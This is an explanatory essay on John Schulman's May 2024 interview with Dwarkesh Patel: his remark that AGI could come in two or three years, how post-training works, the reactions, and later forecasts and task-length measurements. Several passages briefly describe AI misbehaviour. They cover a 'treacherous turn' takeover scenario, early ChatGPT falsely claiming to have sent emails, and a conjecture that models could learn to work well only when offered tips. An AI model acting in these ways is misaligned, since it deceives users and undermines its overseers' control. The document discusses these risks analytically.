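# John Schulman's May 2024 remarks on AGI in two or three years

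## The interview, its timing and its reception

John Schulman is an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In the spring of 2024 he led its post-training team, which turns raw language models into usable assistants. The Dwarkesh Podcast (2024) published *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview of about an hour and a half, on 15 May. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, mostly asked about the technical side of Schulman's job but also pressed him for predictions. Schulman thought AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) could arrive in two or three years, and that the companies building it would then probably have to agree on limits to training and deployment. He also expected models to become far more useful once developers trained them on long projects instead of single steps.

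Neither man defined AGI during the conversation. In an earlier interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, Schulman had defined it as AI that can match or exceed human abilities "in basically every area". He immediately added that the term had become a bit vague, since GPT-4 already surpassed people in many ways.

### Schulman's route to ChatGPT

Schulman studied physics at Caltech and went to Berkeley for a doctorate in neuroscience. He told Manke that his last lab rotation there was with Pieter Abbeel, who was working on helicopter control and towel-folding robots. Schulman liked it enough to change departments. One early project was getting a two-armed robot to tie knots, with surgical stitching in mind. Each demonstration took so much special engineering that he came to doubt the methods would ever work for anything sophisticated. Meanwhile, other researchers were building robust vision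 systems by training large neural networks on lots of data. Schulman wanted the same for robots and concluded that reinforcement learning was the way to get it.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. In practice the reward is noisy, and one big adjustment can ruin behavior that was working. Schulman's best-known algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), keeps the steps small by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in a single update.

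Schulman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before finishing his doctorate. One reason was that people there were willing to talk about AGI at a time when, he told Manke, doing so "seemed crazy".

Schulman told Patel that GPT-2 had not quite convinced him, and that he moved his team to language models only after GPT-3. He then worked on WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser. People usually want to ask follow-up questions, so the next version had to be conversational. The team built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training at the beginning of 2022. By August OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, and for a while people at the company more or less forgot about chat. Thirty or forty friends and relatives tried the chatbot before its release. Schulman told Manke that they basically liked it, "but no one really raved about it". The public's reaction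 to ChatGPT surprised him.

Patel introduced Schulman as the leader of post-training at OpenAI. According to a later biography from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, he co-led that team from 2022 to 2024. In either role, he was among the people best placed to describe how OpenAI's models got their behavior.

### From a base model to an assistant

Patel's first question was what pre-training creates and what post-training does on top of it.

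In pre-training, the developer takes an enormous body of text and code, mostly from the web, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training raises that score. If a certain word follows a certain phrase three times in ten, the model gets its best average score by giving that word a probability of exactly 0.3. That is why Schulman could say that the model ends up "very calibrated".

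The product, called a base model, can take on any persona and continue any kind of document. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Schulman explained that before instruction-following models existed, users had to write an elaborate prompt with examples to get an answer from a base model.

Post-training narrows all this down to one persona, a helpful assistant, and the developer now trains instead for outputs that people like and find useful. Post-training can take surprisingly little data. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a car, though they could do neither. Schulman's team wrote a small set of examples (he remembered "something like 30") in which the assistant explains that it lacks such an ability, and the fix carried over to many other abilities that the examples never mentioned.

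The best-known method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual recipe goes like this:

1. People write good answers, or edit answers that the model has produced, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Schulman favored several rounds with edited outputs, because a model has trouble fitting purely human-written text, even when the text is excellent.
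2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and human raters pick the better one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means about 73%.
4. The assistant then practices by RL, often with PPO, and the reward is the reward model's score.

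Schulman credited the idea to an OpenAI safety paper whose first author was Paul Christiano, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Christiano's group tried it on Atari games and simulated robots, and OpenAI later applied it to summarizing text. The purpose from the start was to get models to do what people want, so RLHF began as alignment research before it became a way to make products. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend.)

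The raters need guidance about what counts as better. In May 2024 OpenAI published a draft of the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. According to *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, the spec was meant partly for these raters. But Schulman thought that raters' choices also capture subtleties that are hard to write down in a manual.

Patel mentioned that the current GPT-4 was rated about a hundred Elo points above the version OpenAI first released, and Schulman said that most of the gain came from post-training. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and a model with a hundred-point lead wins about 64% of them. That's a large improvement without a new generation of base model.

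Schulman openly acknowledged a big limitation, which was that OpenAI tended to train for one message at a time. Judged alone, a short reply that asks a clarifying question looks less complete than a long one that covers every possibility, and he suspected that this was one reason chatbots were so wordy. Because the reward in 2024 mostly concerned single replies, teaching a model to complete a project over hours or days would require a different kind of training.

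### What happened between the recording and the release

Late in the interview Schulman mentions "this document that we're releasing called the Model Spec", and Patel says he got to read it beforehand. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) is dated 8 May, so the two almost certainly spoke before then, at least a week before the episode came out.

On Tuesday 14 May, the day before the podcast, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving after almost a decade. Jan Leike immediately followed with a post that read "I resigned". The two had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. By the next morning, Fortune (2024) was asking whether the company's safety staff was "gradually being hollowed out". On 17 May Leike gave his reasons in a statement that Fortune quoted that day. He wrote that safety culture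 had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership over priorities for quite some time. Before the end of the month Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced a new Safety and Security Committee under his own leadership. Fortune pointed out on 28 May that he had dismantled the previous safety team only weeks earlier.

Schulman succeeded Leike as head of alignment. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported this with an "it seems", and commentators soon treated it as settled. As a result, many people heard the interview as the new head of alignment setting out his views, although he had given it as head of post-training, to an interviewer who mostly wanted to know how ChatGPT worked.

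Schulman had already discussed the subject in the Berkeley interview, where he separated the risk of misuse from what he called a treacherous turn, in which an AI with the wrong goals waits until it is powerful enough and then tries to take over. He told Manke that the second was "quite unlikely" because models learned to produce a single message that a reader would approve of, so they had no long-term goals and no reason to change anything in the outside world. He said much the same to Patel, and this was among the points that alignment researchers and bloggers objected to. The argument depends on models being trained to produce one message at a time, which Schulman expected to change.

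### How people took it

The large news organizations spent that week on the resignations. Reaction to the interview itself seems to have stayed mostly in newsletters and forums.

*On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman*, published on 21 May by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), was the most thorough response. Mowshowitz saw the episode as a lucky chance to learn what Schulman thought before Schulman knew he was about to get the alignment job. He came away "pleasantly surprised and impressed", mainly because Schulman was so willing to say that he didn't know. Mowshowitz wrote that Schulman had no good plan for alignment but was far less confused about that fact than most people in similar positions. Schulman also had no good plan for AGI arriving early at several companies at once, though Mowshowitz had never heard a good one from anybody.

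Elsewhere in his review, Mowshowitz found Schulman's imagined reactions to sudden AGI much too mild, and he disliked a remark about whether an AI with a modest task might seek power to finish it. His broadest complaint was that Schulman, as he read the interview, planned to handle more capable systems with bigger versions of the current messy fixes, and assumed that progress would be gradual enough for them to keep working. Mowshowitz expected them to fail, possibly all at once, when a model became able to outsmart the people applying them. Leike had also warned against expecting the techniques used on current models to work on much more capable ones. Those techniques were Schulman's specialty, which made him an awkward successor to Leike.

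Mowshowitz still called Schulman the best case for the role, given everything else that had happened at OpenAI. Schulman was a co-founder who had created a great deal of value for the company, so he could fight for resources. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had denied the Superalignment team the resources it publicly promised.

One commenter under the review drew the opposite conclusion from the same answers. When Patel asked what being careful would mean if AGI came early, Schulman began his suggestions with "maybe": maybe not training an even smarter version, maybe not deploying at scale. The commenter called this "a lot of maybes for just potentially doing the basics". To the commenter, Schulman seemed to be guessing from general experience, without a company plan, which made OpenAI's talk of safety look like lip service.

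Another comment was about training. Users had found that offering a chatbot a tip sometimes improves its work. The commenter argued that if such conversations end up in the training data, later models may learn that good work follows a bribe, and do worse work when nobody offers one. This is a conjecture, since the evidence was a few viral jokes, but it illustrates the general worry that what developers reward will diverge from what they want. The commenter was alarmed that the new head of alignment had such a simple picture of what drives a model.

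Mowshowitz compared Schulman with other people in the industry, while the first critic compared him with what the job requires, so their verdicts conflict less than they appear to. The critic has a point on the factual question of whether OpenAI had a worked-out plan for early AGI. If it had, a co-founder who ran post-training would very probably have known about it, and he would have had little reason to say "I don't have a good answer to that" when Patel asked what a pause would be waiting for. The interview is much weaker evidence about how Schulman would do a job he didn't yet have.

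On OpenAI's own forum the doubts were of another kind. In *OpenAI Cofounder John Schulman Interview*, a short thread from the days after the release, hardly anyone talked about safety. The posters doubted the progress. One thought that GPT-4o, the company's newest model, would spread existing abilities to more people without raising the ceiling, and said that machine learning projects have a habit of getting to 90% and then eking out marginal gains. Another put the optimism down to fundraising: start-ups have to make outrageous promises, investors know it, and OpenAI's people were doing their job by talking "aspirationally". (A third had a gut feeling that OpenAI was hiding something better.)

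The most useful post proposed a test in which a reasonably skilled employee is told to build a marketing site for a new product, using an existing site as the template and asking a colleague named Bob any questions, and the manager checks back in a week. The poster thought AGI ought to be able to do this, and expected that by 2027 a patchwork of single-purpose tools might too, for a price. The fundraising argument is weaker because it gives a reason to discount what Schulman said but has no bearing on whether he was right. He had also just told Patel that he did not expect AGI within the year, which someone trying to hype a company would be unlikely to say.

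Schulman held the alignment job for less than three months. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, a rival developer. He wrote in a post, quoted by Fortune on 6 August, that he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. He left Anthropic in February 2025, and Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) reported that month that he was chief scientist of the new company, which Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, had started with about 30 people. He still had that title when he returned to the podcast on 11 September 2026, in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

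## The claim that AGI could come in two or three years

Schulman gave his date in passing, halfway through an answer about what rival companies would do. Patel had spent the first quarter of an hour asking what separated the models of 2024 from a human colleague, apart from their inability to stick with a long task. He meant a colleague you could tell to "go do stuff" and trust to get it done, and he asked what was wrong with expecting one by the following year. Schulman said the models had other weaknesses too, such as not thinking hard or not paying attention to what people asked. He didn't expect slightly better coherence to be enough to reach AGI, but he couldn't say exactly what would stop a model from being a fully functional colleague.

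In that case, Patel said, OpenAI should be planning for the possibility of AGI very soon. Schulman thought that "would be reasonable". Patel asked what the plan would be if AGI arrived within a year or so, and Schulman talked about being careful if it came "way sooner than expected". Patel then asked him to suppose that AGI arrived the next year because it turned out to be much easier than people thought, and that several companies were at about the same level. He asked what they would all be waiting for while they held back. Schulman found the game theory a little tough to think through. He said he didn't think AGI would happen the next year but that the conversation was still useful, and added, "It could be two or three years instead." Patel pointed out that this was still pretty soon. Schulman agreed and went straight on to coordination between companies.

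### How much the remark commits him to

Taken literally, the claim commits Schulman to very little. He gave no probability, and "could" covers anything from a 5% chance to a 60% chance or more. He also didn't say what would count as AGI. The transcript on Patel's website is tidied, but the original wording was no firmer. Going by a rough machine transcript of the audio, Schulman said something closer to "maybe it's like two or three years".

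The word "instead" is also ambiguous. Schulman may have been giving his own estimate, or he may have been adjusting Patel's hypothetical so that they could discuss an early AGI without assuming it was months away. The rest of the interview makes the second reading more likely. Some forty minutes later, Patel asked for his modal scenario, meaning the most likely course of the next few years. Schulman described models gaining new modalities, taking on longer coding projects and helping with research, and hoped that people would be "still driving all of this". He didn't mention AGI. He also said that AI could so far help at all with only a pretty small fraction of jobs. When Patel asked about AIs running whole companies, Schulman described a world in which they did everything better than people and were also completely benevolent, and called it "pretty far out".

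If Schulman had expected AI to match people at nearly everything by 2027, he would hardly have described the most likely future that way. He either saw early AGI as a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome, or had a weaker kind of AGI in mind.

The interview contains one real forecast. Patel's last question was about Schulman's median timeline for AI replacing his job. "Oh, it replaces my job?" Schulman asked. "Maybe five years." A median is the date a forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late, so he was giving roughly even odds that AI would replace his job by May 2029.

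The two answers constrain each other. An AGI that met the definition Schulman gave in the Berkeley interview could do his job. So the chance of AGI by May 2027 can't be higher than the chance that AI is able to do his job by then. If OpenAI would replace him the moment it could, that chance is below 50%, because he put the 50% mark two years later. To think AGI more likely than not by May 2027, he would have to expect a gap of more than two years between AI being able to do his job and AI actually taking it. (Such a gap isn't absurd. He told Patel that people might want to keep making the important decisions at a company even when a model could run it.)

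Mowshowitz noticed a related tension and attributed part of it to the definition. He suspected that Schulman and others at OpenAI meant something very weak by AGI, perhaps partly because of the company's deal with Microsoft, whose license did not extend to AGI. He also thought Schulman hadn't taken in what the five-year answer meant. If an AI could do Schulman's job of improving AI models, OpenAI could run a great many copies at once to work on the next model, and progress might speed up enormously. Yet much of the interview sounded to Mowshowitz like planning for a plateau, in which models become more helpful and work for longer without getting that much smarter, even though Schulman explicitly didn't expect one.

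The complaint about Schulman's job is the stronger of the two. He did give five years as his estimate for when AI would replace him, and he barely discussed what would happen to AI research once AI was doing it. The other complaint depends on guessing what OpenAI's staff privately meant by AGI.

### From a possibility to a year

Patel published the episode under a title with the phrase "plan for 2027 AGI", using the later end of "two or three years" and dropping the "could". He called the chapter with the exchange "Plan for AGI 2025", after the year in his own hypothetical, the only date Schulman had rejected. *OpenAI Cofounder John Schulman Interview*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, repeated both titles, so the skeptics there were arguing under a headline that gave a year.

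One newsletter summarized the interview as "AGI 2027; ASI 2029". ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond any person, and Schulman gave no date for it. The 2029 date presumably comes from his answer about his job. But matching Schulman at post-training would not by itself make an AI superintelligent, though such an AI might help someone build a superintelligent one.

### The forecast he had already made in 2022

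Two years earlier, before ChatGPT was public, Schulman had discussed AGI timelines on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. Its host, Robin Chauhan, passed on a listener's request for his median estimate of when AGI would arrive. "Not too far away", Schulman said, but with a lot of false starts. He then gave an estimate for something more definite than AGI. He expected that in "five years or so" AI would be better than humans at most, but not all, of the jobs they do now. For a while people would keep finding things that AI was very good at and things where they wanted to stay in control, so he pictured a gradual process over the next 10 or 15 years.

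Five years from 2022 and three years from May 2024 both fall in 2027. If by AGI Schulman still meant roughly "better than people at most jobs", his 2024 remark repeated his 2022 forecast. If anything, he had become more cautious, since in 2022 he said what he expected and in 2024 only what was possible. The job estimate is also consistent with this forecast. When Patel asked what might still limit models once they could handle long tasks, Schulman suggested taste and the ability to deal with ambiguity, which he thought could matter for research. It would therefore make sense for a researcher's job to be automated a couple of years after most others.

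The agreement between the dates is informative. People often joke that AGI is always the same number of years away. Schulman's date stayed where it was while two years passed, in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. He told Patel that progress since GPT-2 had been faster than he expected, but it doesn't seem to have moved his forecast much between 2022 and 2024. (One could also argue that he never had a precise forecast and that "five years or so" and "two or three years" are both just ways of saying "soonish". With answers this short, it's hard to rule that out.)

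Chauhan had also asked whether a model would one day come out that everyone called the first AGI. Schulman thought people would make that claim "many times" and then realize the model didn't quite do everything they wanted. He expected a long series of models that were superhuman at most things, or at a certain class of things, but had weaknesses that users would discover only after a while.

### Other forecasts, then and since

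The 2024 remark was well within the range of expert opinion as a statement of what was possible. In January of that year, Katja Grace and colleagues published *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task, without help, by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that nothing disrupted scientific progress. That standard is much tougher than doing most jobs, and a 10% chance is enough to justify "could". If the remark meant that such machines would probably exist by 2027, it was twenty years ahead of the survey's 50% date.

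Opinion has since swung in both directions. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin (2026) tries to explain the swings. He says short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. In the second half of the year, he says, people's expected dates for AGI became even later than they had been before reasoning models existed. The episode's reading list includes an article about Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 and an interview with two researchers who thought it was still 30 years away.

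Some of that spread comes from people forecasting different things. The list also links to a question on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, about when the first "general AI system" will be announced. To count, the system has to be able to assemble a complicated model car when connected to suitable robot hardware, so a system that could do every desk job might still not qualify.

By the spring of 2026 some forecasters were moving their dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks what it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Over about three months Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. On most definitions, automating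 software engineering falls well short of AGI. So even forecasters known for short timelines put a smaller milestone about a year after the end of Schulman's three years, although a median of mid-2028 still leaves a good chance that it happens sooner.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, a far more demanding milestone. A single occupation where AI falls short would delay the date. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. Both answers assume that the milestone comes this century, which makes the dates earlier than they would otherwise be. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that it doesn't come by 2100 and, if it does, an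 even chance that it comes by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is then half of 80%, or 40%.

### Whether it has arrived

The two-year mark after the interview passed in May 2026, and the three-year mark falls in May 2027, so as of December 2026 the claim is still open. How accurate it looks so far depends almost entirely on how one defines AGI.

Patel's version of AGI, a colleague you can hand work to, is the easiest to satisfy. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They would probably pass the marketing-site test that a poster on OpenAI's forum proposed in 2024. For software, then, such a colleague seems to have arrived within the two or three years.

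Whether it's a colleague in other kinds of work is less clear, and Patel himself has given the best reason for doubt. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that AI companies were spending heavily to train particular skills into their models in advance, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Human hires learn such skills on the job. Patel argued that the advance training is pointless if models will soon do the same, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. Schulman had agreed in 2024 that something was missing between the huge training run, which produces one fixed model for everybody, and what a model learns during a single conversation and then loses. He thought very long conversations would go quite far toward filling the gap, but that models would probably also need some further training on the job.

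Patel's argument is good but has a flaw. A company could train a model ahead of time in enough skills to cover a large part of office work, even if the model couldn't learn as an employee does. Customers might be happy to call it a colleague, though it wouldn't be much like a person and would probably do badly at any firm with strange, unwritten habits.

The 2022 version, "better than people at most jobs", is harder to meet. Very many people farm, build, drive, cook, clean or look after other people. AI does not do most of that work better than they do, and it won't by next May without astonishing progress in robotics.

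The forecast is easier to defend if AGI only has to do knowledge work. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one participant defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. The forecaster's central scenario seemed to have AI taking half of all knowledge jobs within ten years of AGI, or 5% a year. A skeptic therefore asked whether the forecaster would bet at three to one, the odds that match a 25% chance, that employment in knowledge-based fields would fall by 5% by the end of 2027. One reply in the thread was that replacement would start with a few early adopters and speed up later. That seems right, and it makes employment a poor test. Jobs can survive for years after a machine can do them, and they can also disappear for reasons unrelated to AI. But even judged by ability alone, it would be a stretch to say that AI was able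 to do 90% of knowledge work by December 2026.

By the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, the answer is no, because the panel's median forecasts are more than twenty years away. Its members answered in April and May 2026, before the models released that summer and fall came out, but they would have to revise their forecasts drastically to move from 2047 to 2027.

Some people think AGI is already here. The economist Tyler Cowen said so of o3 in April 2025, and the podcast host Nathan Labenz discussed the question with Mowshowitz in *Is o3 AGI?*. The following year the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital announced that AGI "is here, now". *2026*, its essay for founders, argues that agents able to work through long tasks are "functionally AGI". The firm recalled that when it asked leading researchers for a definition years before, they said they each had their own but would know AGI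 when they saw it. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so one should probably discount its enthusiasm a bit. It is harder to discount the view of Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher who has worked on safety. In August 2026 he said that we may already have passed the threshold.

Achiam and the forecasting panel seem to be more than twenty years apart. Most of that gap surely comes from how they define AGI, since a system can be general without beating the best tenth of lawyers, editors and accountants. Still, what Schulman told Chauhan to expect may be his best prediction on the subject. It closely matches both the announcements and what followed the one about o3, when the people who had been so impressed were moving their predicted dates later by the end of 2025.

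His five-year estimate for his own job can be checked without defining AGI, although he left that job three months later, which makes the check slightly harder. According to a summary on daily.dev, he discussed the uncertainty of AGI timelines in a December 2025 interview with the coding-tool company Cursor. He also said he used Cursor, Claude Code and GPT-5 Pro, with AI searching the literature and helping him develop ideas. About a third of the way through the five years, then, AI was assisting him in his research. In September 2026 he was still chief scientist at Thinking Machines, and the estimate had two years and eight months to run.

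## The claim that training on long tasks would produce capable agents

Early in the interview Patel asked what progress would look like over the next five years. Schulman said that "even in one or two years" models would handle much more involved tasks, such as a whole coding project. In May 2024 a chatbot typically suggested how to write one function. Schulman pictured a model that took high-level instructions, wrote the files itself, tested the program, looked at the output and perhaps tried again. If he was right, such models would exist by May 2026 at the latest.

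### How it was supposed to work

Schulman thought models were bad at long tasks largely because they had hardly been trained on them. Most of the training data consisted of single steps. Developers could now train models on entire projects, with RL or some other method, and he expected "a lot of low-hanging fruit" because so few people had tried this.

Schulman mentioned that a developer could judge either the final output or each step. Suppose a model attempts the same programming task sixteen times and the program passes its tests four times. If the reward comes only at the end, training makes every action in those four attempts a little more likely, including the useless ones. Over enough attempts, the useful actions appear in successes more often than the rest, so training raises their probability the most. This is inefficient because each attempt gives only one number for hundreds of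 actions. Rewarding each step gives the model much more to learn from, but somebody has to know which steps are good.

Occasional mistakes also matter more on longer tasks. An agent that fails at 1% of steps and never recovers will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100). If it fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, it will finish about 90% of the time. So Schulman's other prediction, that stronger models would get better at recovering from errors, matters about as much as the one about training.

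He expected models to need very little data to learn to recover from mistakes. Any varied data set contains a few examples of someone getting back on track, and a strong model would generalize from them. One reason to believe this was that roughly 30 examples had taught ChatGPT what it couldn't do. He also told Patel that an assistant trained only on English conversations behaves sensibly in Spanish, and that training on text alone carries over to images.

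Patel then said that models could work coherently for about five minutes, and that people wanted them to do tasks that would take a person an hour, then a week, then a month. He asked whether each step would take ten times as much computing power. Schulman agreed that longer tasks would need more intelligence and cost more to train, but he doubted there would be a "really clean scaling law", a regular relationship between computing power and performance. He thought there might be sudden jumps, after which a model could handle much longer tasks.

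Schulman got this idea from how people plan. RL algorithms usually discount the future, so a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its value, where γ is slightly less than 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away is worth less than a twenty-thousandth of an immediate one. People don't seem to discount this way. They can state a ten-year goal in a sentence and then reason about it the same way they reason about next month. Schulman thought models might be able to do the same, since they also work in language.

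### Practice, thinking time and the hundred Elo points

Patel had heard two ideas for teaching models to reason. In one, the model tries many trains of thought during training and learns to follow those that reach the right answer. In the other, it uses extra computation to talk to itself before answering a user. Schulman expected combining the two to work best.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 four months later, in September 2024. The company reported that the model's results improved both with more RL in training and with more time to think when answering, the combination Schulman had described. He doesn't deserve much credit for the forecast, because he was head of post-training at OpenAI and presumably had some idea what the company was about to release.

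Schulman could also cite past results, since he credited post-training with most of GPT-4's gain of about 100 Elo points. A gain of 100 points implies that the newer version wins 64% of comparisons with the older one, by the formula 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)), whereas two equal models would each win 50%. But those comparisons mostly involved single chatbot replies, and Schulman said that people like bullet points and big dumps of information. The gain is good evidence that post-training could still bring easy improvements, though it has little bearing on whether a model could finish a project.

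Schulman expected post-training's share of computing power to grow from what was then a "pretty lopsided" ratio. He argued that a model's own output was already better than most of the web, so at some point it would make more sense for the model to think for itself than to keep imitating web pages. Developers did scale up RL enormously over the following year.

### Whole coding projects

The coding forecast came true early. In February 2025, nine months after the interview, Anthropic released Claude Code, which writes files, runs them, reads the error messages and tries again. How large a project such an agent could finish was a separate question.

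METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published the best-known way of measuring this in March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) contains a diagnosis that closely matches Schulman's: agents had more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills that any single step required. METR gives the same software tasks to skilled professionals and to AI agents. It records how long the people take and how often the agents succeed, and then fits a curve. In simplified form, an agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

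1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, and h is therefore called the 50% time horizon. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is only a quarter as long.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists many ways to misread the horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times less. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. And a thousand one-hour math problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

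In the original study, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the best model of early 2025 had a horizon of a little under an hour. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record then, at about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about twelve hours, though with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained too few long tasks. By the May 2026 deadline, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. So by then an agent could probably do a day's programming if someone had specified the job properly.

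### Up Patel's ladder

Going from five minutes to an hour takes 3.6 doublings. Going from an hour to a 40-hour week takes another 5.3, and from a week to a working month of about 170 hours another 2.1, for a total of 11. At seven months per doubling, that would take 77 months, until October 2030.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. At that rate, the 11 doublings take about 47 months and end in April 2028. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's summary of the press coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), also gives a doubling time of four months and describes the trend as still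 exponential.

Actual progress was faster than either rate implies. Starting from five minutes in May 2024, a model would have reached about 40 minutes by February 2026 at the slow rate, or just under two and a half hours at the fast one. Opus 4.6 was at about twelve hours. The gap is surely due in part to Patel's five minutes being a round number he came up with in conversation.

Another part of the explanation may be that the first large increase in task length was unusually easy. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that difficulty hardly rises at all between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that could do the two-minute tasks could nearly do the half-hour ones. This is the nearest thing in the data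 to the jump that Schulman thought possible. Above half an hour, each further multiple was hard again, so going from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are a factor of ten.

The time horizon grew faster over time, but without any obvious jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen decent arguments that greatly scaled-up RL would push the horizon to eight hours by August 2025, which did not happen. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and saw no very large jumps "despite large scale-ups in RL".

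These rates are more trustworthy than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as big as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon could easily be five hours, or more than 24.

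Schulman was right to doubt that there would be a clean law, if only in a narrow technical sense. METR plots the horizon against release date, and over those years developers increased their computing power, improved their methods and collected more data. The plot is strikingly regular, but it doesn't show how much computing power each increase in the horizon requires, which is what Patel asked.

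It also can't show by itself that training on long tasks caused the improvement. The best evidence that it did comes from comparing where progress sped up with where it didn't. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and RL is therefore easy to apply. It found no such acceleration on WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on that setup, but cautions that there was only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

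Models have still improved rapidly on WeirdML. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which relies on a language model's guesses of how long each problem would take a person, found that the horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. But the horizon doubled four times in the 15 months before o1-preview, which reached 6.2 hours, and fewer than three times in the 17 months after it. If RL on long tasks had made models more coherent at everything, one would expect the horizon to have grown faster after o1-preview than before it.

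This evidence supports Schulman's main claim and counts somewhat against the claim about small amounts of data. Practice on long tasks made models much better at the kinds of long task they practiced. The benefits spread to other work more slowly than the story of the 30 examples suggested, and AI companies were still paying to train models in particular office skills at the end of 2025.

### What was still missing

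Besides poor coherence, Schulman expected "other miscellaneous deficits" to hold models back, and he named several.

He was least worried about access to tools. Models in 2024 often couldn't use ordinary software, but he called such barriers mundane and expected vision to let models use websites designed for people. That has largely happened. Agents now routinely browse the web, run commands and operate programs, and developers worry at least as much about restricting their access as about providing it.

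Ambiguity is a harder case. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have an automatic test for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The agents' results also dropped substantially when the scoring was holistic instead of algorithmic.

The size of this gap is in dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models as of 1 September, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes.

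Twelve minutes is hard to reconcile with agents that do a day's programming, though the 80% threshold probably explains some of the difference. If a fifth of the jobs that employees hand over are impossible, or so badly described that nobody could do them, no model will reach 80% at any length. Naam also had to infer the METR-style numbers from a broader index of capabilities. Still, a factor of 33 is too large for these reasons to explain easily. Someone who read METR's chart as a forecast of what an agent would do with ordinary work would have been badly misled.

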